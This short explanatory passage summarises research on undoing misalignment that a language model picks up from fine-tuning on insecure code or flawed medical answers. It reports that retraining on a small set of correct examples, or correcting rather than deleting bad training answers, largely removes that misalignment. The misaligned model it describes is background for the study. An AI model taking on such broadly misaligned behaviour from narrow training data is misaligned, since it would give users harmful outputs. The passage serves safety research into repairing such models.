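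Misalignment caused by fine-tuning can be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which removed almost all of the misalignment. Training it on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well.

Fixing the data first is better still, and correcting bad answers seems to work better than deleting them. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), rewriting a quarter of the answers in a medical mixture cut misalignment by 9 percentage points in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, while deleting the same answers had no clear effect. Part of the reason may be that deletion also shrinks the dataset. If 50 of 100 answers are bad, deleting 25 of them leaves 25 bad answers out of 75, or 33%, while correcting them leaves 25 out of 100.
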